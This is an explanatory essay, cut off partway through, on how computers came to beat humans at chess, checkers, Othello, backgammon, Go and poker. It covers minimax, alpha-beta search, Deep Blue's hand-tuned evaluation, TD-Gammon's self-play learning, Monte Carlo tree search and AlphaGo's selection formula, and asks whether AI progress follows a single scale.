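# How computers became superhuman at chess, Go and poker, and whether AI progress follows one line or many

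## The three victories and the question they raise

Computers play chess, Go and poker better than the best humans. They reached that level over about twenty years, using a different main technique in each game. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how their program Libratus beat four specialist professionals in January 2017 over 120,000 hands of the two-player game. In 2019 its successor Pluribus beat professionals in six-player games.

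According to *Mastering Games with AI* (Allen, 2018), Deep Blue examined 100 to 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula of about 8,000 features that people had designed. AlphaGo also looked ahead, but at far fewer positions. Its neural networks, trained first on human games and then on games the program played against itself, selected the moves to examine and evaluated which player had the better position. Libratus computed a betting strategy meant to hold up against any opponent.

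People disagree about what this sequence means for AI as a whole. On the single-line view, AI moves along one scale, and general methods drive it. Learning and search get better as computers get faster, and sooner or later they displace whatever people have devised for one problem. On the ecosystem view, research produces a growing variety of techniques, each suited to some problems and of little use on others, so "how far has AI got?" is a bit like "how far has evolution got?" The ecosystem view, when people argue it from games, bundles three claims:

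1. Different techniques won the different games.
2. Those techniques do not carry over from one game to another.
3. Therefore AI progress has no single scale.

Historical evidence can settle the claim about different techniques, though the answer depends on how finely one sorts them. Deep Blue and AlphaGo both look ahead through possible moves, and Allen calls AlphaGo a marriage of the older search tradition with neural networks. Only experiments can show whether techniques carry over. Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta, whose group worked on poker for years, said in Communications of the ACM's *AI Holds the Better Hand* that "the techniques developed for perfect-information games don't work in imperfect-information games." The claim about scales is an inference. It could be false even if the other two are true, because separate techniques might all improve with the same input,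 such as computing power, and their results might then rise together. It could also be true with the other two false, if one method mastered every board game while AI's abilities elsewhere rose and fell independently.

### Three things "general" can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether success in one game carries over to others arises because people use "generalise" for three different achievements. The first is a retrained method, meaning one algorithm that learns each game from scratch. The standard example is AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Given only the rules, the same algorithm learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in separate training runs. The second is a single trained system, which plays many games without further training, as a person who knows both chess and poker does. The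 third is a borrowed component, a part of one program that reappears in another.

Deep Blue passes only one of these three tests, because it shares a technique with programs for other games. Alpha-beta search, its way of skipping pointless branches while looking ahead, had already been used in Arthur Samuel's checkers program decades before. The finished machine could only play chess, and Allen points out that engineers would have to redesign the scoring formula for any other game. AlphaZero's method can be retrained for different games, but the network that learned chess cannot play Go. Brown and Sandholm say that the techniques behind Libratus use no expert poker knowledge and apply to many games with hidden information, though the strategy Libratus computed is good for one form of poker.

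### Game trees and evaluation functions

A game tree starts from a chess position and has a branch for every legal move, then a branch for every reply, and so on until every line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. In principle, the full tree is enough to solve the game by working backwards from the endings. On my turn, a position is worth as much as my best move, and on my opponent's turn, it is worth as little as the opponent can make it. If one of my moves allows replies that leave me at +3 or −5, and another allows replies that leave me at +1 or 0, the opponent will choose −5 after the first and 0 after the second, so I should play the second.

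The trouble is the size of the game tree, which has roughly *b*ᵈ lines if there are about *b* legal moves per turn and games last *d* turns. The paper that introduced AlphaGo (Silver, Nham and colleagues, 2016) put *b* at 35 and *d* at 80 for chess, and at 250 and 150 for Go. That makes about 10¹²³ lines for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) illustrates how early the difference appears. After one move by each side, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000.

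So a program has to stop early and guess how good the position is. In 1950, Claude Shannon proposed looking a limited number of moves ahead, then applying an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without playing it out. The simplest version counts pieces. The main differences between Deep Blue and AlphaGo are where this function comes from and which branches the program follows.

### When some of the facts are hidden

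Chess and Go are games of perfect information, meaning both players see the whole position. Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player holds cards the others cannot see. Backgammon involves plenty of luck from the dice, but both players see the same board, and Bowling says that randomness "is not nearly as hard a problem" as hidden information.

Hidden information changes what counts as a good strategy. In chess, some move is best, and it stays best even if the opponent knows it is coming. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed plan loses to an opponent who knows it, as "always rock" loses every round to "always paper". The only safe strategy is to choose each option at random with probability one third. Every reply to that strategy breaks even on average, and if both players use it, neither can gain by changing alone. A set of strategies with this property is called a Nash equilibrium.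 In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees that no opponent can push its average result below the value of the game.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from that ideal. Brown and Sandholm define it as how much more the strategy would lose, on average, against a worst-case opponent than an exact solution would. "Always rock" has an exploitability of one stake per round. Playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of a quarter of a stake per round, because the opponent's best reply, paper, wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

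A program's exploitability and its record against actual opponents measure different things. In rock-paper-scissors, a random player only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while a player who tried to exploit that habit would win easily. A program can also beat everyone it meets and still have a large weakness that nobody has noticed. When Brown and Sandholm removed rarely chosen actions from a poker strategy, it tended to do better against programs that do not adapt, but it also became more predictable and therefore more exploitable.

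A chess program can choose a move by searching forward from the current position, but a poker program must also consider hands the player was not dealt. Suppose the pot holds $100 in the last round of betting, and a player who has either an unbeatable hand or a hopeless one bets $100. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance at $200. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest, for an average of zero. The opponent should always call if the player bluffs more often than that, and always fold if the player bluffs less often. The right play with the hopeless hand therefore depends on what the player would have done with the unbeatable one.

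### How large the games are

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two hidden cards. Five shared cards then appear face up in stages of three, one and one, and players bet before the first stage and after each stage. A player wins the pot if everyone else folds. Otherwise, the best five-card hand wins it. Limit hold'em fixes the size of bets and caps the number of raises. No-limit hold'em lets a player bet any whole-dollar amount from a set minimum up to all their chips.

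*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives exact counts of the game states and decision points in both two-player versions. A game state is one possible sequence of deals and bets, with every card visible. A decision point groups all the states that a player cannot tell apart. Before the shared cards appear, for instance, a player knows only two cards, and the opponent may hold any of 1,225 pairs. The player has to treat all 1,225 cases alike, so they form one decision point.

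| Game | Positions or decision points | Sequences of play |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions | about 10¹²³ |
| Go | 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions | about 10³⁶⁰ |
| Limit hold'em, two players | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points | 3.16 × 10¹⁷ |
| No-limit hold'em, two players, $20,000 each | 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ decision points | 6.31 × 10¹⁶⁴ |

The figure for chess positions is an estimate. Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* reached it by drawing two million random arrangements of pieces and checking which of them could arise in a game. The Go figure is an exact count from Tromp's *The Number of Legal Go Positions*. A Go position is legal if every connected group of stones touches at least one empty point, and about 1.2% of all the ways to fill or leave empty the 361 points pass that test. The sequence counts for the two board games assume games of ordinary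 length. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) proves that the number of games the rules permit is vastly larger.

These numbers are a weaker guide to difficulty than one might expect. The poker programmers' annual competition once used blinds (the forced opening bets) of $1 and $2 with $400 per player, a game of about 10⁵¹ states. In 2010 the competitors chose to multiply all the money by fifty. The strategy is nearly the same, since stacks are still worth 200 big blinds, but the number of states rose to 10¹⁶⁴ because players could choose among many more bet sizes, such as $101 instead of $100. Limit hold'em has fewer decision points than checkers has positions, yet a program took the world checkers title in 1994, while limit hold'em was not essentially solved until 2015, when Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy so close to equilibrium that a human lifetime of play would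 not expose its flaws.

### What it takes to call a program superhuman

Winning a match is weak evidence if the match is short or the game depends on luck. In 1980 the backgammon program BKG beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1. Hans Berliner, who wrote the program, analysed the games and concluded that Villa had played better. He estimated that a good intermediate player would win a match of that length against a world-class player about a third of the time. The useful standard for "superhuman" is therefore a win over the best humans, under stated conditions, across enough games that luck is an unlikely explanation.

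By that standard, Deep Blue's match against Kasparov is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The machine won two games, lost one and drew three. With three decisive games, one side had to finish ahead, and a machine only as strong as Kasparov would have done so half the time. Kasparov was certainly the right opponent, with a rating at an all-time high of 2820 according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. But the firm evidence for superhuman chess comes from later engines, which play far better than Deep Blue on a small fraction of its hardware.

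AlphaGo's 4–1 win is also weaker evidence of superiority than it looks, since an equal player would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. A later version, AlphaGo Master, removed the doubt in January 2017 by winning all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. An equal player would have less than a one in 10¹⁸ chance of doing that.

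A player's rating draws on results against many opponents. In the Elo system, a player *D* points ahead should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 200 points means about 75%. The formula works well within one pool of players. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero 327 points above AlphaGo Master, which predicts a score of 87%, and Zero won their 100-game match 89–11. The formula is less reliable between pools. Allen compared the chess engine Stockfish, rated about 3450, with Magnus Carlsen, rated 2843, and gave the engine a 97% chance. But that figure is only a rough conversion, because Stockfish's rating came from games against other engines and Carlsen's from games against people.

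Poker players measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb per hand. A hundred mbb per hand equals ten big blinds per 100 hands, the unit most professionals use. A player who folds every hand of the two-player game loses 750 mbb per hand. Libratus won 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands with a $100 big blind. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reported the resulting lead as about $1.7 million. Brown and Sandholm give the probability of such a result by luck as 0.0002, which implies a margin of chance of roughly 40 mbb per hand either way. Over 1,000 hands the margin would have been about eleven times wider, or some three times Libratus's edge, and the result would have been almost no evidence of which side was better. This calculation treats the hands as independent and alike, which they were not quite, because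 the humans adapted and Libratus patched its strategy overnight. Still, Libratus beat each of the four professionals separately, and they had an incentive to play well because $120,000 of the prize money depended on how well each did against it.

Playing conditions matter as much as the number of games. In Go, the weaker side can place extra stones before play begins, and the number needed to make a match even measures the gap between the players. The 2015 version of AlphaGo gave the leading Go programs four extra stones and still won more than three quarters of its games against them. Thinking time and hardware can also shift results. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, it used the same two-hour limits as the match in Seoul, and Zero won 100–0 with 4 of Google's specialised chips against its opponent's 48. The ratings above come from games played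 at five seconds a move. Libratus's result applies to two-player poker in which both sides start every hand with $20,000.

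## Chess to 1997: deep search with hand-written evaluation

When Shannon (1950) set out the plan behind Deep Blue in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, no computer had yet played the game. Deep Blue beat Kasparov almost fifty years later. Shannon ruled out perfect play because a machine that checked a million lines of play a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

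Shannon's sample evaluation function gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracts the opponent's total. A king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. If White is a rook ahead but has one isolated pawn and ten fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 5 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.5. The pawn penalty and the value per move were Shannon's rough guesses, and he thought that experiments should settle the weights.

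Judging each move by the opponent's best reply is called minimax, because White, who wants a high score, picks the maximum of the minimum scores that Black would allow. Chess programmers call one move by one side a ply.

Shannon described type A programs, which examine every line to a fixed depth, and type B programs, which follow only the promising lines but continue until the position settles down. He preferred type B because examining every line three moves ahead for each side meant about a billion positions. Even at a million positions a second, which he considered very optimistic, that would take more than 16 minutes per move. By contrast, when the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked a chess master to think aloud about a position, the master considered 44 positions.

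Most early programmers agreed with Shannon. But a type B program needs a quick rule for discarding moves, and good moves often look terrible. Shannon warned that a move which leaves a piece open to capture may be very strong. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers allowed type A programs to overtake it. Cray Blitz, the computer world champion of 1983, started out as a selective program. Its programmers switched to searching every move once they had a faster machine, because the time saved by selective search was often not worth the risk of missing a good move.

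### Skipping branches without changing the answer

Faster computers were only part of the reason. The other part was alpha-beta search, which gives the same answer as minimax while skipping most of the tree. Suppose White has two moves, and Black has two replies to each:

```
White to move
├── Move A            worth 3
│   ├── reply 1:  3
│   └── reply 2:  5
└── Move B            worth 2 at most
    ├── reply 1:  2
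    └── reply 2:  skipped
```

The program examines move A first. Black would choose the reply worth 3 over the one worth 5, so move A is worth 3. The program then turns to move B and finds a reply worth 2. It can skip the last reply to B, whether that is worth 100 or −100, because Black will never let move B be worth more than 2 and White can already get 3. Alpha-beta is named after two numbers that the program carries through the tree. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of (here 3), and beta is the score Black can already be sure of.

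With 35 legal moves per turn, minimax to a depth of 8 plies has to score 35⁸ positions, about 2.25 trillion. Alpha-beta needs only 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million, if it always tries the best move first. To prove that a position is worth at least 3 to White, the program needs just one good move at each of White's turns, but it has to check all 35 of Black's replies. Each side has four turns in eight plies, so this takes 35⁴ lines. Proving that the position is worth at most 3 takes another 35⁴ lines with the roles reversed, and the two sets have one line in common. With perfect ordering, a computer can therefore look about twice as many plies ahead in the same time.

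With the worst ordering, alpha-beta saves nothing. If the program had looked at move B first in the example above, it would have had to examine all four replies. Programmers therefore put a lot of effort into finding quick ways to guess which moves are good, such as trying captures first. The most useful technique is iterative deepening. The program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the best move from the previous round. With good ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six (the square root of 35), so all the earlier rounds together add only about a fifth to the work of the last one. The program also has a move ready whenever its time runs out.

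Stopping at a fixed depth causes a different problem. If the last ply of a line is White's queen capturing Black's, the formula puts White nine points ahead, even though Black will recapture on the next move. Shannon proposed scoring only quiet positions. Later programs do this with a quiescence search, which continues each line through its captures until the position is quiet. These programs can still miss threats that take effect just beyond the search limit, a problem programmers call the horizon effect.

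In the opening and the endgame, programs can look moves up. Shannon suggested storing a few hundred standard openings. For endgames, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built databases by working backwards from every possible checkmate with a handful of pieces. The databases record the outcome of each position and how many moves it takes. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that Thompson once gave a grandmaster the winning side of an endgame that could be won within 50 moves, and the grandmaster failed to win it in time against the database.

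### Deep Blue

Thompson's chess machine, Belle, also gave Hsu the idea for Deep Blue. Belle played at master level using special-purpose hardware, and Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, wondered what would happen if such a machine ran a thousand times faster. He told the Computer History Museum that his team at first cared only about speed, not intelligence. When asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, Kasparov answered, "No way" (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). Later that year the team's machine, Deep Thought, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen. Kasparov easily won a two-game match against Deep Thought in 1989, and IBM hired several of the team's students to build a stronger machine.

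The 1997 machine, Deep Blue, was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes and 480 custom chess chips, 16 per node. Each chip could generate moves, run alpha-beta search and score positions by itself. Ordinary processors searched the upper part of the tree and passed the positions they reached to the chips, which searched the last few plies. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who designed the machine, measured an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of that year's match.

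They also list search extensions among the main reasons for Deep Blue's success. An extension follows some lines deeper than the rest, for instance when one reply is so much better than the others that the player is nearly forced to make it. After the 1996 match, the team said in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the machine examined all moves to 12 plies and some lines further. Deep Blue was thus a type A program for the first 12 plies and a type B program after that.

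Hsu's team learned from its 1996 loss to Kasparov that speed was not enough. Its slides for the chip-design conference Hot Chips list chip speed as secondary. The team aimed to fit every evaluation term from the chess books onto one chip, and to add a term for every known weakness of computer players. Between the 1996 and 1997 matches, the number of features rose from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. In 2005, Hsu remembered only about 3,000 terms. The team often split one chess concept into several adjustable values, so he was presumably counting differently.

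Much of the new knowledge came from Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster who played against the machine daily. In what he called take-back chess, he retracted moves and tried others until he found exactly where the computer went wrong. Beginners learn to put their rooks on an open file, a column with no pawns on it. Benjamin pointed out that this often just leads to both sides exchanging rooks, and it can be better to line up rooks on a file that is still closed and keep the option of opening it. Hsu had never seen this idea in the computer chess literature, and the team built a bonus for it into the hardware.

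The tuning could also go wrong. Shortly before the 1997 match, an automatic procedure suggested giving much more weight to king safety. The team raised those values so far that they hit their upper limit, and in game 1 Deep Blue could not distinguish a king in bad trouble from one in terrible trouble. People made the final adjustments, but learning programs helped. Jonathan Schaeffer and Aske Plaat mention in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that IBM's Gerald Tesauro helped tune the evaluation with the same technology he had used for TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to play backgammon about as well as the best humans. Deep Blue's hand-written evaluation therefore drew partly on a quite different line of research.

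For openings, Deep Blue had a book of about 4,000 positions, mostly Benjamin's work, and a larger database that scored moves by how they had fared in 700,000 grandmaster games. For endgames, it had databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces.

### The two matches

Kasparov and Deep Blue played six games in Philadelphia in February 1996 and six in New York in May 1997. The running scores list Kasparov's points first.

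| Game | 1996 winner | Running score | 1997 winner | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep Blue | 0–1 | Kasparov | 1–0 |
| 2 | Kasparov | 1–1 | Deep Blue | 1–1 |
| 3 | draw | 1½–1½ | draw | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | draw | 2–2 | draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | Kasparov | 3–2 | draw | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | Kasparov | 4–2 | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |

In 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of its match against Garry Kasparov, the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. At the end Kasparov was threatening checkmate, but Deep Blue could ignore the threat because its search had found that its own attack was faster. Kasparov then worked out the machine's weaknesses. In game 5 the IBM team turned down his draw offer, and Deep Blue lost. In game 6 he kept the position closed and improved it slowly, while Deep Blue moved its pieces into a corner where they had almost nothing useful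 to do.

He planned to do the same in 1997. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov described his strategy as avoiding early confrontations, playing slowly and waiting for the computer to make positional mistakes. It worked in game 1 but failed in game 2. Deep Blue lined up its pieces on a closed file, as Benjamin had taught the team, and Kasparov spent the whole game defending. He resigned, trusting the machine not to have missed a draw, and learned the next day that he could have forced one by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other side cannot escape.

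One quiet bishop move bothered Kasparov most. He had expected a computer to use its queen to win pawns, which would have given him counterplay. Chabris's *Brave New Chess World* reports that when Kasparov was asked after game 3 whether he suspected human intervention, he brought up Diego Maradona's illegal "hand of God" goal against England in 1986. He wondered how a machine could find a move that only the best players in the world would find, and then overlook an easy draw.

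Schaeffer and Plaat thought any chess programmer could explain these moves. Deep Blue normally took about three minutes a move but spent about fifteen on the bishop move. A queen move looked best at first, but its score dropped as the search went deeper, and the bishop move kept the gains without giving Kasparov his counterplay. Deep Blue could see all of this within its search horizon, but the perpetual check lay a few plies beyond it. They added that Kasparov had missed the "easy" draw too. *A Match for All Seasons* (Chabris, 2002) reports that Chabris was in the Deep Blue control room throughout the match and that nobody intervened. The match's appeals committee also rejected the allegation. The search horizon is a better explanation than a hidden grandmaster, who could account for the bishop move but hardly for the blunder a few moves later.

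Kasparov had better chances than Deep Blue in games 4 and 5 but won neither. In game 6 he played a risky line of the Caro-Kann Defence, Deep Blue gave up a knight for a pawn, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. His spokesman said at the time that Kasparov had mixed up the order of two moves. Hsu thought Kasparov had gambled, which fits Kasparov's later account that he did not expect a computer to sacrifice a knight without a concrete gain.

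It was a reasonable gamble. Hsu said that commercial programs of the period lost badly from the same position because they won back a pawn and gave up the attack. Deep Blue was two points down in material after the sacrifice, but its evaluation valued the danger to Kasparov's king at three points, so it kept attacking. Hsu believed that even the 1996 version of Deep Blue would have lost from there. If he is right, hand-written knowledge decided that game, and more speed would not have made up for a lack of it.

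Some of Kasparov's other complaints were fairer than the one about cheating. He objected that IBM was player, organiser, arbitrator and sponsor, that he had faced a hostile atmosphere, and that he still had not received the full printouts of the machine's calculations. Schaeffer and Plaat conceded the point about IBM's roles, since everyone supposed to be impartial was on IBM's payroll, but noted that this had not bothered him when he won in 1996. During the match, IBM agreed to print the logs and have them sealed. Afterwards Kasparov's side received the log for game 2 and complained that it lacked the information they needed. Kasparov had also seen none of the machine's earlier games. Price (1998) reported in *Deep Blue -- Part II* that Hsu explained this for the 1996 match by saying the chips had arrived in January and the team had assembled the machine only two weeks before play began.

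Kasparov demanded a rematch of ten games over twenty days, with an independent organiser and the logs of ten practice games in advance. IBM's designers would not commit. "There are a lot of great chess players," Joe Hoane said, according to Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch*. In January 2000 Hsu published an open letter saying that Kasparov had effectively backed down from his own challenge, according to *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000).

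Without a rematch, nobody could find out whether Kasparov would have adapted to the machine as he had in 1996. Schaeffer and Plaat, who admired Deep Blue, thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. In October 2002 the next world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz, a program running on a commercially available computer. In 2005 the chess computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, 5½–½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. Chess computers were therefore clearly superhuman only from around 2005, eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

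### Checkers, Othello and the limits of the recipe

Chess programs borrowed alpha-beta search, which works for any two-player game with perfect information, provided someone can write a decent evaluation function. Schaeffer led the team behind Chinook, the checkers program that took the world title in 1994. Like Deep Blue, it relied largely on deep alpha-beta search, an evaluation function that people had written and tuned by hand, an opening book and very large endgame databases. Chinook lost its first title match, in 1992, to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games in forty years. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. The first six games of the 1994 rematch were draws, and then Tinsley withdrew because of illness, which gave Chinook the title. In 2007 Schaeffer's group proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, using a database of all 39 trillion positions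 with ten or fewer pieces.

In Othello, a game of flipping discs on an eight-by-eight board, Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in August 1997, three months after Deep Blue's victory. Logistello also used alpha-beta search, but its evaluation function was different. Buro chose which patterns of discs it looked at, such as those along the edges and diagonals, and computed their values statistically from millions of positions. So by 1997, alpha-beta search had carried over to three games, and data had begun to replace hand-tuning in the evaluation function.

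This record gives some support to both the single-line and ecosystem views. The search method was general, and it improved with faster hardware for decades without much change. Stockfish, a leading modern chess engine, still uses a version of it. The knowledge was specific to each game, so what Benjamin taught Deep Blue about rooks was no use to Chinook, which played checkers.

The weakness of Go programs showed how much this method depended on that knowledge. In 1997 many people who had been playing for less than a year could beat the best Go programs. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur who also wrote Go programs, gave the program Many Faces of Go a 29-stone head start and still won.

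The usual explanation for why Go was harder for computers than chess is that it has about 250 legal moves per turn, against 35 in chess. At 200 million positions a second and with perfect move ordering, a 12-ply search takes about 18 seconds in chess and about 28 days in Go. But an 8-ply search in Go takes only about 40 seconds, and a chess program can play a decent game at that depth. A Go program would still have played poorly at 8 plies, because nobody knew how to write a formula to evaluate the positions at the end of the search.

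Simply counting the pieces works surprisingly well for a chess program. In Go, the stones are all alike, and a player can lead in captured stones while losing badly. The outcome depends on which groups of stones will survive and how much territory they will surround. Whether a group survives may depend on a fight that lasts for dozens of moves, and the fight's result may depend on a stone on the other side of the board. Strong players judge this largely by eye and cannot fully explain how, so it is hard to turn their judgment into thousands of features the way Benjamin and Hsu did for chess. Quiet positions, where a formula would be most reliable, are also rare until late in the game. Searching deeper does not help much if the scores at the end of the search are mostly noise.

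Poker stopped the recipe for another reason: with the opponent's cards hidden, alpha-beta has no known position to start from.

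## Go to 2017: learned judgement and self-play

AlphaGo's designers dealt with the evaluation problem in Go by combining two older ideas. One was to train a neural network to judge positions by having it play against itself, which had worked for backgammon in the early 1990s. The other was to judge a position by finishing the game many times with random moves, which Go programmers developed into a strong method from 2006 onwards.

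### A backgammon program that learned from its own games

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs become useful. Gerald Tesauro of IBM first trained one, Neurogammon, on records of expert backgammon games. It won the 1989 Computer Olympiad but was only a strong intermediate player. His next program, TD-Gammon, trained on games against itself instead of expert games.

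Deep search is impractical in backgammon. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) counted 21 possible dice rolls per turn with about 20 legal moves for each, or about 400 branches per ply, compared with about 35 in chess. TD-Gammon therefore looked only a ply or two ahead and depended on its evaluation function, a neural network that estimated from a position how likely each side was to win. Playing both sides, the program scored every position it could reach with the current roll and moved to the best one.

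The "TD" stands for temporal-difference learning. Suppose the network puts White's chances at 60% after one move and at 50% after the next. The later estimate is closer to the end of the game and so probably more accurate, and the training procedure shifts the weights to bring the earlier estimate down towards 50%. If Yₜ is the estimate after move *t*, the change in the weights *w* is

Δw = α · (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

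where *k* runs over all the moves so far, α is a small step size and ∇Yₖ is the direction of change in the weights that raises the estimate Yₖ fastest. The factor λ spreads the correction to older estimates. With λ = 0.5, an estimate from three moves earlier gets an eighth of the correction that the latest one gets. When the game ends, the actual result takes the place of Yₜ₊₁. Real information about who wins therefore enters at the end of the game and works its way back towards the opening over many games.

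The weights started random, and the early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed pieces and to avoid exposing its own. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, and the self-taught program became much stronger than any earlier backgammon program.

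In 1991 TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against world-class players. A later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. That is near parity over a small sample, so TD-Gammon does not count as superhuman, but it did change how people play. For thirty years, experts had answered certain opening rolls by putting a single checker on an exposed point and hoping the opponent would not hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another move, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from tournaments.

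Tesauro doubted that the method would work as well for chess or Go. Dice push a self-taught player into many kinds of positions, whereas a program without them may see only a narrow range and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself, so Tesauro suggested adding randomness artificially. In backgammon, simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" are also enough to beat a typical beginner, which gives the network something to build on. In Go, the value of a stone depends much more on the stones around it. The self-taught Go programs of the following years reached only a weak amateur level.

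### Judging a position by random playouts

A finished game of Go is easy to score, even though an unfinished one is hard to judge. So a program can estimate who is ahead by playing random moves for both sides until the game ends, repeating this many times, and counting each side's wins. Go programmers call each random game a playout or rollout. Both sides play equally badly, so the one with the better position tends to win more often.

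Plain averaging is wasteful. Coulom's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* estimates that a precision of one percentage point takes about 10,000 playouts per move, or 2.5 million for a position with 250 legal moves. Plain averaging is also misleading. If a move sets a trap that one good reply refutes, a random opponent will usually miss the reply, and the move looks excellent.

Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, addressed both flaws in 2006 by building a search tree out of the playouts. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, he directed more playouts to the moves that had done well so far, for both players. As the refutation of a trap collects more and more of the playouts, the average for the trap falls towards its true value. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeats four steps, usually thousands of times per move:

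1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree downwards. At each position it picks the move with the best score, which combines the move's results so far with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
2. **Expand.** When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. **Evaluate.** It estimates who will win from there, originally by one random playout.
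4. **Back up.** It adds the result to the running totals of every move along the path.

When time runs out, the program normally plays the move it visited most often, because the move with the highest average might owe that average to a handful of lucky playouts.

Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, played on a 9×9 board. It won a six-round tournament, though Coulom thought luck was probably a main reason. In 100-game matches against GNU Go, a conventional program, it won 25% with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen. Coulom noted that it lost mostly through long tactical sequences and won by judging the overall position better, roughly the reverse of what people expected from a computer. He did not think the method would scale to the full 19×19 board, where searching the whole tree "does not seem reasonable".

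*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) reports that Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) took programs on the full board from beginner-to-intermediate ranks to strong amateur ones within about five years. By then, the program Fuego had also beaten Zhou Junxun, a professional of the highest rank, on the 9×9 board without a handicap.

By 2015 the two best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached the rank of 6 dan amateur on KGS, an online Go server. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) rated Crazy Stone at 1,929 and the European champion, Fan Hui, at 2,908. That gap implies that Crazy Stone would win about one game in 280 against him, although ratings that compare people with programs are rough.

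Other groups were also adding neural networks. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) reports that a Facebook program reached a solid 5 dan and that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Coulom had expected computers to need another ten years to beat a top professional, while the poker researcher Michael Bowling had said at most five. The best forecast was a simple extrapolation by Hiroshi Yamashita, who predicted in 2011 that computers would be superhuman at Go within four years and was off by one year.

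### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the four steps of MCTS and put a neural network into two of them. Its policy network took a position and gave every legal move a probability, and its value network took a position and predicted the winner. In the selection step, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move. "Visits" is how often the search has tried the move, "total visits" is the total for all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

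For example, when *c* = 1 and a position has had 100 visits, move A might have a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.6 and 90 visits, while move B has a Q of 0.45, a P of 0.4 and 10 visits. Move A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/91, or about 0.57. Move B scores 0.45 + 0.4 × 10/11, or about 0.81. The search tries B next, although its average is lower, because 10 visits give little evidence about a move that the policy network rates highly. If B's average stays at 0.45, it gets the next 26 simulations before the search returns to A. If B turns out to be better than A, it gets most of the visits from then on.

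The older rule in Coulom's slides added a bonus that depended only on how often the program had tried each move, so the search had to try every move, even absurd ones. AlphaGo's rule multiplies the bonus by P. In the example above, an unvisited move with a P of 0.001 scores only about 0.01, and its bonus does not reach 0.5 until the position has had 250,000 visits.

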